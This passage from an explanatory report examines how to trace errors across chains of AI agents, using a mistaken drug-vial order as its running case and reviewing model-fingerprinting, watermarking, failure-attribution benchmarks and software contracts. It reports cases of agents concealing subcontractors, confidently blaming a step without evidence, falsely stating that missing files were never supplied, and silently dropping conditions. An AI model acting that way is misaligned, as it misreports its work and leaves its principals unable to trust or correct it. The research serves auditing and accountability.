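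Chance errors can't explain that many mismatches. On services whose true model the researchers knew, the method missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so 24 honest services should have produced about one mismatch. But one reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. A reseller has little reason to supply a larger model than the customer paid for, so the closest match may not always be the model that answered. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match supports but does not prove a conclusion about the model's identity.

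A service can match a model's fingerprint and still perform differently from the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% through Google's own interface. According to the paper, differences in accuracy, response time or metadata show that a service departs from the official one, but not why.

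KBF's field tests flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models. Some platforms sell the same model at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 on five of seven platforms and the more expensive version on one. We would expect this if some sellers were saving money by substituting cheaper models, but Fang and colleagues say independent evidence is needed to find the cause. Neither group chose its resellers at random, so the percentages don't apply to the whole market.

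### From a different model to a different company

Even with a perfect test of this kind, the clinic would learn which model wrote the reply, but it wants to know whether another company took part. A different model does not imply a different company, since B's operator may use several models or replace one overnight. The test may also give a positive result when the model is the same. IRIS compared companies on OpenRouter that host the same open model, and 14 of 15 pairs looked different. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to differences in numerical precision and low-level software. B could therefore look like a new agent after its operator moved it to another data centre.

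The opposite error is at least as likely. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so B and C may well use the same one. If their replies then have the same statistics, q equals α, the denominator in the formula for ε̂ is zero, and more queries will not help.

The clinic also has no trusted reference. IRIS and KBF get theirs from a trusted source of the advertised model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) run their own copy of an open model. For each of many prompts, they rank one reply from the service among many from the copy, then check whether the ranks are evenly distributed. For the clinic, P would have to be the distribution of replies when B works alone, and no certified copy of B working that way is available. B's old replies could serve as a reference if the clinic knew that B wasn't using C at the time. If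 B has always used C, the old replies contain C's work too. For a one-off task, there may be no old replies.

If B sent only stock lookups to C and answered everything else itself, a request for coin flips would not reveal the delegation. The clinic would have to test B with stock lookups, and the estimate would apply only to those. Providers can also disguise their output.

The tests are therefore most useful to a customer who regularly sends B many similar tasks and wants to know whether to investigate how B gets them done. They are poor evidence of who did the lookup for a particular order.

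### Marks that cooperating agents put in their text

Detection is much easier if the agents help. The keyed signals described in the previous section come from Implicit Execution Tracing, a method Nian and colleagues published in March 2026. It gives the auditor a reference for each registered agent, and the clinic has no such reference for B.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score and then drawing one, with higher scores making a token more likely. Implicit Execution Tracing shuffles the list of tokens in an order that depends on the agent's secret key and the last few tokens. It then raises some scores slightly and lowers others, in a pattern that also depends on the key, and undoes the shuffle. An auditor who has the key can repeat the shuffle and see whether the agent's choices fall on the raised positions more often than chance would allow. One token says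 very little, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × Σ x_j(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

The score x_j(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's key. The method attributes each stretch of text to the agent with the highest average score across that stretch.

In tests of a small model on arithmetic and school mathematics, the marks changed accuracy by no more than chance could explain. Nian and colleagues also gave each agent its own key under two older marking schemes, which assigned 74–84% of tokens to the right agent, slightly fewer than their own method did.

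The marks helped more with naming the responsible agent than with finding the decisive step in the failure. In the failed runs whose logs had lost the agents' names, they raised how often a method located that step by only one to four percentage points.

In the vial case, C's mark would survive in any passage that B copied into its reply. This is an advantage over the traceability extension, where B can leave C out by not listing it. But the published method always picks the best match among the agents in the auditor's register, so it would need a "none of these" answer before it could point to an unregistered subcontractor.

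The method also works only if agents agree to mark their output, and an operator that wants to hide a subcontractor is unlikely to choose one that does. The marks are useful to companies that have agreed to be traceable and want to find out later who wrote a text, for instance after someone has copied it into an email and lost the logs.

### Duties to disclose subcontractors

The clinic could also require B's operator to name any subcontractors it uses, as European Union law already does for personal data. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf needs the customer's written authorisation before bringing in another processor. If the customer gives a general authorisation instead of approving a particular company, the processor must announce any addition or replacement beforehand so that the customer can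 object. In either case, the processor must bind the new company to the same data protection obligations and remains liable to the customer if that company fails to meet them.

An order for 500 vials contains no patient's name, so Article 28 would probably not have applied to the lookup. The clinic would have needed a similar clause in its own contract. With that clause, the clinic would have known that C existed and whose logs to ask for, although a list of approved subcontractors doesn't show which of them handled a given order. A stricter clause could require B to name every outside agent in each reply, and B could put the names in A2A's free-form metadata field.

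A reply that names no other agent is weak evidence that the delegate did the work itself. In the follow-up study of crowd workers, the researchers asked everyone afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT for the task. Of the 31 workers whom reliable signs had identified as users, only 11 admitted it. If delegates were equally frank and B passed on 30% of its tasks, B's silence about an order would lower the probability that it had passed on the order from 30% to about 22%. A company with a contract to lose is presumably more honest than an anonymous worker with a dollar at stake. If delegates disclosed 90% of the tasks that they passed on, silence would lower the probability to about 4%. The clinic doesn't know which disclosure rate is closer to B's.

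A ban would also have a limited effect. When the researchers told the crowd workers not to use a language model and showed them the text as an image so they couldn't copy it, estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. A gentler request to summarise "in your own words" made no significant difference.

B's operator may also be silent because it doesn't know that the work was passed on. If it buys model access from a reseller that hides its suppliers, it can answer the clinic's question honestly and still be wrong about who handled the order.

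## Finding the hop where an error entered

Suppose B's operator admits that C took part in the vial order. The clinic still has to find out whether the wrong strength entered during C's lookup or later, when B handled C's answer. Researchers call this kind of problem failure attribution, and since 2025 they have been measuring how well language models can solve it.

A typical test gives a reader, usually a language model, the trace of a failed run, which is a log of numbered steps with one agent acting at each. The reader has to name the decisive step and the agent responsible for the failure. Naming the step is harder than naming the agent because one agent may act dozens of times in a run. A single hop between two companies can also contain many steps, most of which the delegator never sees.

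### Two definitions of the decisive step

Most of this research uses the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with the correct action, keep all earlier steps, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake was decisive when

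Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

A mistake is decisive if correcting it would turn a failed run into a success. A run can contain several such mistakes, and the decisive step is the earliest of them. Without that rule, the last step would often qualify too, because correcting a wrong final answer makes the run succeed. Usually someone reads the log and judges what would have happened after a correction, although a few methods rerun the system to find out.

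*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition for TraceElephant, its collection of failed runs. There, the decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake doesn't make failure inevitable if a later agent has the job of catching it. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it, so the decisive step is the verifier's.

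The two definitions can name different parties in the vial order. In one of the four histories, C got the strength wrong and B repeated it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive step is C's lookup, since a correct lookup would have led to the right order. Under TraceElephant's definition, the answer depends on who had to check:

- If nobody had to check C's answer, the decisive step is still C's lookup.
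- If only B had to check it, the decisive step is B's failure to do so.
- If A had to check the confirmation while the clinic could still cancel the order, the decisive step is A's failure to object.

Zhang and colleagues' definition could also point to A, if "the usual strength" counts as a mistake, because a number in the instruction would have prevented the error. So people who agree on every event may still blame different agents. Applying TraceElephant's definition also requires knowing each agent's duties. Messages between companies may not mention these, so the clinic would have to check its contracts.

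### Who&When and its uncertain labels

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers) for failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs in which agents tried to answer questions that required web searches or work with files. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the particular question. The other 58, many of them much longer, came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents such as a web browser.

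The researchers tested three ways of having a language model read the logs. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. On the Magentic-One runs, the best method found the step 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

The labels were part of the problem. Three experts spent about 84 hours writing them, and each felt unsure about 15–30% of their own, which they settled by discussion. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the experts' initial disagreement at about 20%. They also reviewed 29 of the runs themselves and considered the label uncertain in 14.

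Nine of the 14 runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. In five runs, the blame was hard to divide between two agents. For example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated control when it could have reported the problem. In seven runs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

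Both models scored much lower when the label was uncertain. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%.

In and colleagues, whose three experts often marked different steps, go further and attribute the low scores in earlier work to the assumption that each failure has one correct step, not to weak models. When they asked models the same question several times, the range of answers matched the range of expert views well. But GPT-5 still missed about half of the clear cases, so uncertain labels can't be the whole explanation. The uncertain runs may also be harder to follow, which would lower the models' scores even with perfect labels.

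### What is lost when readers see only outputs

Who&When records each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. For TraceElephant, they ran three agent systems 380 times and kept the 220 failures, with the full input and output of every step, the tool logs and a description of the system. Annotators working independently agreed fairly well on which agent and step were responsible, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

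The researchers then hid parts of the trace from a language model that could search through it:

| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs and the description, the model found the step only slightly more than half as often. Outputs show the order of events but not what each agent knew. If an agent leaves a fact out of its answer, it may have ignored the fact or never received it, and the error would have entered at a different step in each case.

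In these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the scores for the full trace fell to 59% and 26%. The higher figures are the fairer comparison in that respect, because the clinic knows which strength it needed.

### A fault that stays hidden for several steps

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) studied which parts of a trace a reader needs. They generated the runs with a program and planted the faults themselves, so they knew where each fault began.

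In every run, a chain of software components has to update one particular record, such as an order or a support ticket, and then check the result. The components refer to the record by a label, and a registry lists which record each label stands for. A fault develops as follows:

1. One component chooses a label that exists but belongs to the wrong record. Nothing fails at this point.
2. Several steps later, another component looks up the label and gets the wrong record.
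3. A tool updates that record without any error message.
4. A final check finds that the right record hasn't changed.

Something similar would happen in the vial order if C picked the wrong order to cite and answered "same strength as order 4471". The answer would look normal until B looked up order 4471 and found 10 mg/ml.

The benchmark has 108 matched pairs of faulty runs and 96 runs without a fault. The two runs in a pair have the same task, kind of fault, wrong update and failed check. They differ only in which component chose the wrong label.

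Zhu and Pu gave these runs to five language models. With the full trace, all five recognised nearly every failure. In 85–97% of the faulty runs, four of them also found the step where the fault began, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 34%.

The researchers then tried restricted views, which kept fields such as the type of event, the tool, its status and the links between events. Two of these views contained only fields that fit common monitoring standards. The models still scored 99.5–100% at detecting failures, on a measure that counts both missed failures and false alarms. But they found the step where the error began in at most 0.5% of the faulty runs. They named the right component about 10–11% of the time, as expected from picking one of the nine components at random.

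Zhu and Pu removed one kind of information at a time to see which mattered most. Removing the decision content, here the chosen label, reduced the step accuracy of all five models to zero. Removing the registry left it at 9–66%, depending on the model. Removing the tool inputs and state changes did little harm, and four of the five models did as well as before or better. Extra detail about later events may have drawn the models away from the step where the error began.

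The score of zero is partly a result of the design. The fault is choosing the wrong label, so hiding the labels hides the fault. Hiding them also makes the two traces in a pair identical, so a reader who gives the same answer to both can be right about only one, but could still get half of the runs right by luck. The models got none right because 98% of their answers named the step that looked up the label, where the wrong record first became visible.

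### Naming a culprit when two origins fit

Zhu and Pu also used the identical traces to test whether models recognise when the record isn't enough to answer a question. They told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases.

No model named an origin when the traces contained little information, but most models often did when the traces contained a lot, although the extra details were the same for both possible origins. A stricter instruction to rule out the alternatives before answering helped three of the five models.

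| Model | Named one origin | Named one origin under the stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

All of these answers were unsupported, even those that happened to be correct. The stricter instruction also increased the share of answerable questions that GPT-5.6 Sol declined, from 24% to 34%.

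An investigator who gives a long log to a language model should therefore not assume that the log contains the answer just because the model gives a definite one. It would help to first test the model on a few pairs of invented logs that are identical even though the error entered at different hops.

### How far the synthetic results can be trusted

TelemetrySuffBench is synthetic, and its main part covers only one family of faults. Zhu and Pu's second set of runs came from the same generator, so its similar results don't show that the findings hold elsewhere. They also tested another kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92% of 25 faulty runs with the full trace and in none without the decision content.

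The researchers also tested the five models on 218 of the real failures in TraceElephant. The models found the decisive step in 10–24% of them when the text was available and in none when it was blanked out. Hiding the text therefore lowered accuracy on real failures too, but accuracy there was low even with full traces.

Planted errors can also be too easy to spot for reasons unrelated to tracing them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined three other benchmarks that contain planted errors. In one group of 311 runs, a simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time found every error, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole runs, found 59%.

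In another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, the same kind of classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Xu and Gao conclude that a high score doesn't prove that a reader compared the steps with each other. They did not audit TelemetrySuffBench, but some of the same caution applies to its best scores.

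### The best results in 2026

Rearranging a long log may make errors easier to follow. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with two stages. First, a language model turns the log into a network. Each node covers one or more steps by an agent and summarises what the agent received and produced. An arrow connects a node to a later one that reused its work, with a note on what the later node reused and how that went wrong. Then a second model starts at a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if it can confirm from the original log that the error came from there.

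On the 125 shorter Who&When runs that Opus 5 could process, this method found the decisive step in 55.2% and the responsible agent in 71.2%. The same model found the decisive step in 46.4% when it read the plain log.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also work backwards from the final failure. They mark where an error enters, which agents pass it on and whether any agent corrects it, and look separately for loops in which agents keep repeating the same failed attempt. This leaves at most four candidate steps. For each, they use a model to judge whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure.

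Other groups got similar results with simpler methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) just asked recent models to identify the decisive step (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*). In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) selected steps for a model to read closely, using repeated details, such as numbers, and handovers between agents.

| Source | Step found, shorter runs | Step found, Magentic-One runs |
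|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues, August | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, October | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October, best model in each column | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, November, best overall result | 54.8% | 29.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Luo et al. gave their model the correct answers to the tasks, but Bakish et al. and Liao et al. did not. The percentages in Zheng et al. are consistent with samples of 63 and 28 runs, about half of the benchmark. Four percentage points on the shorter runs is about five runs, so the table doesn't establish which method is best.

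All of these scores are well above the 14.2% in the original Who&When study, but much of the rise came before 2026. Bakish and colleagues list two methods from 2025 that found the step in 47.5% and 51.6% of the shorter runs. Better models and better procedures both contributed. Liao and colleagues list 16% on the shorter runs for a model that reads the whole log at once, and their own procedure reached 50% with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Opus 5 reached 46% without a special procedure.

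Long runs are still difficult. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The method found the exact step in at most 23.6% of them and came within five steps in 36%. None of the eight other methods they ran on LongRCA found the exact step more often.

### Why readers blame a later step

An error often becomes visible only after the step where it enters. That step may look normal, because a reader can recognise the mistake only by comparing it with the task or an earlier step. Later steps contain obvious signs, such as a wrong record or a failed check, so a reader who looks for the first thing that seems wrong will tend to pick a step that is too late.

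In Zhu and Pu's restricted views that still listed tools and statuses, 98–99% of the models' answers named the wrong update, which was only a consequence of the fault.

The real failures in TraceElephant show a similar pattern for Magentic-One, one of the three systems. The model found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan at the start may do no visible harm until the system has tried and failed to carry it out. In the other two systems, accuracy was about the same throughout, so early errors are not always harder to find.

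Following an error backwards should help most when the error began well into the run, because there are more earlier steps to confuse it with. Bakish and colleagues found this with Sonnet 4, an older model. For errors at step 5 or later, its accuracy rose from 10.8% with the plain log to 40.5% with the influence graph. When Sonnet 4 named the wrong step from the plain log, it still named the right agent 76% of the time.

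In the clinic's record, the first visible sign of trouble is B's confirmation of 10 mg/ml. A reader who relies on that sign will name B as the source of the error in all four histories. This is right if B misread its own memory, but wrong if the error came from C or the catalogue. In the remaining history, A's wording fitted two different orders, so naming B is at best only partly right.

### From one system to a chain of companies

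Most of the figures above describe readers who could see the steps inside one system. The clinic can see only its own exchange with B, so the tests that hide information are a closer comparison, though none matches a boundary record exactly. The clinic has the full text of its messages, which Zhu and Pu's restricted views omit, but it lacks the list of internal events that those views include. Their test without decision content is similar to the clinic's position in that it shows the effects of a choice but hides the choice itself.

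Another difference is that the responsible agent always appears somewhere in the benchmark's log, and Zhu and Pu gave their models a list of possible components. If C made the mistake and B never mentioned C, the clinic's list of possible sources would not include C.

The clinic's task is easier in one way, because it may need to know only which company's hop introduced the error, not which of 156 steps. The scores for naming the agent are closer to this task, and TraceElephant's score with outputs alone was 54%. That would be useful for deciding whom to question first, but it is far too low for deciding who should pay.

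More boundary records could narrow the search without exposing any agent's internals. Suppose the clinic obtains the messages between B and C. If C's reply contains 10 mg/ml, the error had entered by the time C answered. If it contains 1 mg/ml, the error entered afterwards, at B. In a longer chain, an investigator can look for a hop where the request was correct but the reply was wrong.

This works only if the messages contain something the investigator can check. If a reply said "same strength as order 4471", the investigator would need to see that order as it stood at the time. The companies could avoid this problem by requiring their agents to write the drug, strength and quantity in full at every hop, which would add only a few words to each message. The comparison would still end at the last recorded hop. If C had passed the lookup to a fourth company, the messages between B and C would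 look the same, and the error would appear to have entered at C.

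## Deciding whether the instruction or its execution was at fault

Even after an investigator traces the wrong strength to the exchange between A and B, the two companies may disagree about whose mistake it was. The distributor can point to the vague words "the usual strength", and the clinic can answer that B should have known what they meant. Programmers can settle such disputes exactly if both sides agreed beforehand on what each had to do for the other.

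### Preconditions and postconditions

A function is a piece of a program that other parts call with an input and that returns an output. A software contract attaches two conditions to it. The precondition limits what the caller may send, and the postcondition limits what the function may return. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, give this example:

f : int [> 9] → int [0, 99]

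The contract requires the caller to send f a whole number greater than 9, and requires f to return one between 0 and 99. If the caller sends 5, the contract monitor blames the caller. If the caller sends 12 and f returns 150, the monitor blames f. The monitor never inspects the inside of f, so it could assign the same blame from a boundary record and a copy of the contract.

A contract covers only the conditions written into it. The paper's first contract for a square-root function requires only that neither the input nor the result is negative, so a function that gave 7 as the square root of 9 would pass. A stricter version also requires the square of the result to be within 0.01 of the input, so the same answer would fail because 7 squared is 49.

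Blame is harder to assign when the caller hands over another function for the callee to use. Findler and Felleisen's rule is to blame whoever supplied the bad value. Suppose a caller gives g a function whose contract says it accepts only numbers above 9 and returns a number from 0 to 99. If g calls it with 0, g is to blame. If g calls it with 10 and it returns −10, the caller is to blame for supplying that function. Something similar happens when a delegator tells a delegate which source to use. If A had told B to take the strength from a particular catalogue, and the entry was wrong, A would be to blame under this rule even though B placed the order.

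### Why blame may not lead to the bug

*Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) tests whether programmers who follow the blame eventually find the defect. Its introductory example is a program that lists prime numbers. In it, `sift` removes the multiples of a given number, `sieve` calls `sift` repeatedly, and `primes` passes on the result and is specified to return only primes. A bug in `sift` causes the program to list 4 as a prime.

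The monitor blames `primes` because only `primes` has a contract precise enough to detect the error. If the programmer then writes a precise contract for `sieve`, the monitor blames `sieve` instead. It blames `sift` only after the programmer has made the contract for `sift` precise too.

The researchers planted bugs in seven programs to make 228 faulty versions, and followed the blame along 43,745 sampled paths as the contracts became stricter. In six programs, every path ended at the faulty component. In the seventh, 276 of 3,728 paths ended at the wrong one. In these failures, one component took too many numbers from a shared sequence, leaving a later component with a number it couldn't use. The later component got the blame, and the language's standard contracts couldn't shift it. The bugs were artificial, so the success rate for real ones may differ.

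A broken contract therefore shows which party didn't deliver what it promised, but the defect may have arisen earlier in the chain. Bredereke, Larsson and colleagues (2006) suggest in *04511 Breakout Group* that blaming the wrong component is sometimes better than blaming none, because it starts the investigation. That is reasonable inside one company, where a mistaken accusation may waste an afternoon of a programmer's time, but it could do much more harm between companies.

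### Judging components by a single run

A component can also break its contract without affecting the outcome. In *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality*, Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer propose to separate the failures that affected the outcome from those that didn't by working out what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. They name the liability of component suppliers as one use for the method.

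*Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) presents a related method for conditions close to the clinic's. The investigator has the inputs and outputs from one run, can't see inside the components and can't run the system again. The paper's example is an operation with a laser scalpel. The laser and the patient's ventilator must never be on together, because a laser in concentrated oxygen can start a fire.

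The patient's oxygen level was 98, above the threshold of 95, so a coordinating program should have turned the laser on and the ventilator off. It sent the opposite commands. The ventilator's controller executed its command and turned the ventilator on, but the laser's controller also turned the laser on, contrary to its command.

The coordinator and the laser's controller both broke their contracts. The method replaces each of them, on paper, with a component that keeps its contract. A correct laser controller would have left the laser off. A correct coordinator would have left the ventilator off. Either change would have removed the danger, so each component counts as a culprit by itself. In general, for a set S of faulty components,

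p(S) = (reconstructed runs without the failure) / (all reconstructed runs)

A contract may allow more than one output, so there can be several reconstructed runs. Wang and colleagues blame S only if p(S) = 1 and no smaller set within S also meets that condition.

The reconstruction needs an assumption about faulty components that the investigator hasn't replaced, and Wang and colleagues assume that these would have given the same output whatever their input. This could easily mislead an investigator of a chain of agents. Suppose B had promised A vials of 1 mg/ml, C wrongly told B that the strength was 10 mg/ml, and B repeated it. B and C both broke their contracts. If C had correctly answered 1 mg/ml, B would probably have repeated that too, and the error would not have happened. But under Wang and colleagues' assumption, B would still have written 10 mg/ml, so the investigator would clear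 C and blame only B.

A badly written contract also distorts the result. If the coordinator's contract had mistakenly allowed the reversed commands, the coordinator would no longer count as faulty, and all the blame would fall on the laser's controller. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the whole system be safe whenever every component meets its contract. A single designer can check this before the system goes into use, but when a chain of companies negotiates each contract separately, perhaps nobody has seen all the contracts.

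Without such a check, the patient could receive the wrong strength even if everyone kept their promises. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes a similar point about accidents from interactions between controllers that all work as designed, and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the system.

### What the vial order promised

An investigator can check the drug, the quantity of 500 vials and the Friday deadline in A's instruction, and B's confirmation matches the quantity. But neither message contains the number that "the usual strength" stands for. B failed to supply the usual strength in most of the histories that fit the record. If the phrase could have meant the strength of either of two past orders, though, B may have done what A asked. So the record doesn't establish that anyone broke a promise about the strength.

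Now suppose that A had written, "Order 500 vials of drug X, 1 mg/ml, by Friday. If you cannot supply that strength, refuse." If B sent the same confirmation of 10 mg/ml, it would break its promise, whatever happened inside B or any agent behind it. The two messages alone would be enough to establish this, but where the error entered would be as uncertain as before.

The companies could also agree standing terms before the first order. The original messages, with "the usual strength" left in, would then give different results under different terms:

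| Standing term about strength | Who broke it? |
|---|---|
| None | Nobody |
| B supplies 1 mg/ml unless an order states another strength in figures | B |
| Every order from A states the strength in figures | A |

In the last case, a contract monitor would have stopped the order before B began. But B accepted it, so the distributor might still share responsibility. Some formal contracts allow for this. In *A trace-based model for multiparty contracts*, Hvitved, Klaedtke and Zălinescu attribute each breach to one or more parties.

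Exact terms require the clinic to know the right figure. If A wrote 10 mg/ml by mistake, B would be right to deliver it. But exact terms also give B a reason to be precise with its own delegates. If B told C that the strength must be 1 mg/ml and C arranged vials of 10 mg/ml, B could hold C responsible for the error. If B asked C only to "look up the usual strength", B would be in breach of its terms with A and might have no claim against C.

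The companies could go further and agree in advance who is liable for each visible malfunction. *Apport des méthodes formelles pour l'exploitation de logs informatiques* (Astefanoaei, Gössler and colleagues) describes this as one of two options in a French project on software liability. A clause might make the distributor liable for every confirmation whose strength differs from the order. The clinic would then not need to investigate the cause, although the distributor would still want to if it hoped to recover the money from someone else.

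### Failures in systems that use ordinary language

Most instructions to agents have no such terms, and it is hard to measure how often the instruction is at fault. The best-known figures come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems. In the latest version, a language model labelled 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

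| Category in MAST | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design, including specification of tasks and roles | 44.2% |
| Poor coordination between agents | 32.3% |
| Missing or faulty verification | 23.5% |

MAST's figures don't quite support the claim *ToMAS* (2026) draws from them, that most failures come from defects in specification and coordination, not from weak models. The system design category includes agents that repeat finished steps or don't recognise when to stop, and a better model might avoid both. It also includes disobeying the task specification, which makes up 11.8% of all failures and which Cemri and colleagues say may stem from the system's design, a poor prompt or the model itself. So even a full trace often doesn't show whether the instruction or its execution was at fault. The traces also come from models of roughly the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation,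 and the study left out closed systems.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with incomplete instructions when they work for different people. The study covers more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent ran in its own container, with private documents and instructions, and could reach the others only by message.

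In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to write a document with the help of specialists who held some of the sources. The researchers varied whether the assignment named the missing sources and who had them. The lead could always consult a directory of the specialists, but whether it contacted them depended mostly on the assignment's wording. When the assignment didn't mention the missing sources, lead agents often wrote the document without them.

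One assignment, for a report on zoning rules, referred to "the attached ordinance excerpts", which were not among the lead agent's files but were in the only other agent's. The lead didn't ask for them, said that nobody had supplied them, and took every standard from another document. A language model graded the report 0.91 out of 1.

Both the instruction and its execution were at fault here. The assignment referred to an attachment that was missing, and the lead could have obtained it with one message. Correcting either fault would have been enough, as with the coordinator and the laser's controller, so an investigator doesn't have to blame only one.

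### Giving the same instruction to twenty delegates

An investigator can test how other delegates interpret the instruction. In the vial case, the clinic could give 20 independent delegates A's message and an order file in which most orders are for 1 mg/ml and the latest is for 10 mg/ml. Without the file, the delegates couldn't work out "the usual strength", just as readers of failure logs were less accurate when the inputs were missing.

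Suppose that 12 delegates choose 1 mg/ml, 5 choose 10 mg/ml and 3 ask which one the clinic wants. B's reading would be less common than the other, but hardly eccentric. With so few delegates the estimate is rough. Five out of 20 is 25%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. If none of the 20 had chosen 10 mg/ml, the clinic could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such delegates would do so, since

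(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

These calculations assume that the delegates are independent. Twenty copies of the same model are not, and even different models may share habits from similar training data. If the readings of any two delegates have a correlation of ρ, then n delegates provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 delegates and a correlation of 0.3, that is only three. The clinic should therefore use models from several developers, with different system prompts, and include some people who place such orders for a living.

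It should also repeat the test with "1 mg/ml" in place of "the usual strength". If all 20 delegates then order the right vials, the original wording caused those delegates' earlier errors. If five still order 10 mg/ml, something in the file or the task is misleading them, and clearer wording alone might not have helped.

The comparison shows whether B's reading was a common one, but not what B knew. B's memory might contain a note from last month saying that the clinic always means 1 mg/ml. If so, the five delegates who chose 10 don't excuse B. Or B's operator might have given it access only to the latest order, in which case the 12 who chose 1 mg/ml had information that B lacked. The comparison also can't show that B's 10 came from how it read the phrase. B may have settled on 1 mg/ml, like most of the others, and then copied the wrong number.

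### When a delegate should ask

The three delegates who asked are evidence too. They suggest that a careful reader could see the ambiguity from the message and the file. A delegate can't ask about every detail, since the delegator would soon find it easier to do the work itself. A reasonable rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the delegate's reading is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose that B had a 25% chance of being wrong, that replacing the vials would cost €2,000 and that the delay from a question would cost €5. The expected loss from guessing is €500, a hundred times the cost of the question, even before counting any harm to a patient. If the phrase had been "the usual packaging", guessing might have been fine.

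The record is fairly good evidence on this point. The clinic's log shows that B never used A2A's INPUT_REQUIRED state. It doesn't show whether B noticed the ambiguity or asked somebody else, such as C.

In MAST, failing to ask for clarification makes up 6.8% of the labelled failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that delegates responded differently when a request assumed they had documents they didn't have. Some reported the problem, including one that opened its reply by explaining that it had only one email and listing five documents it lacked. Others filled the gaps with assumptions without saying so.

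A delegate can often state its assumption without stopping work. If B had written "Ordered: 500 vials, 10 mg/ml, the same as your last order," A could have objected before delivery. The clinic would also have had B's account of how it had interpreted the instruction, though it would still have to trust that B's account was accurate.

### When the delegator garbles the request

The vague words may have come from A rather than from a person at the clinic. Suppose the clinic's pharmacist told A, "We need 500 vials, 1 mg/ml," and A shortened this to "the usual strength". B would have received the same message, so the comparison test would give the same result and B would have the same duty to ask. But A would have caused the defect in the instruction, and the investigator could discover this only from the messages between the pharmacist and A.

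When an agent passes on part of a task, it may drop, narrow or broaden a condition that its user set, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this scope distortion. They describe such changes as frequent but don't give a rate, and they say that their claims concern which failures occur, not how often.

In one of their runs, a coordinating agent handling a discount request asked a legal specialist whether an approval was on file. The specialist sent one with conditions, including a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewals. The coordinator never passed the approval on to the agent that kept the customer database, so the final entry lacked these terms. Someone who looked only at the database might wrongly blame the agent that kept it.

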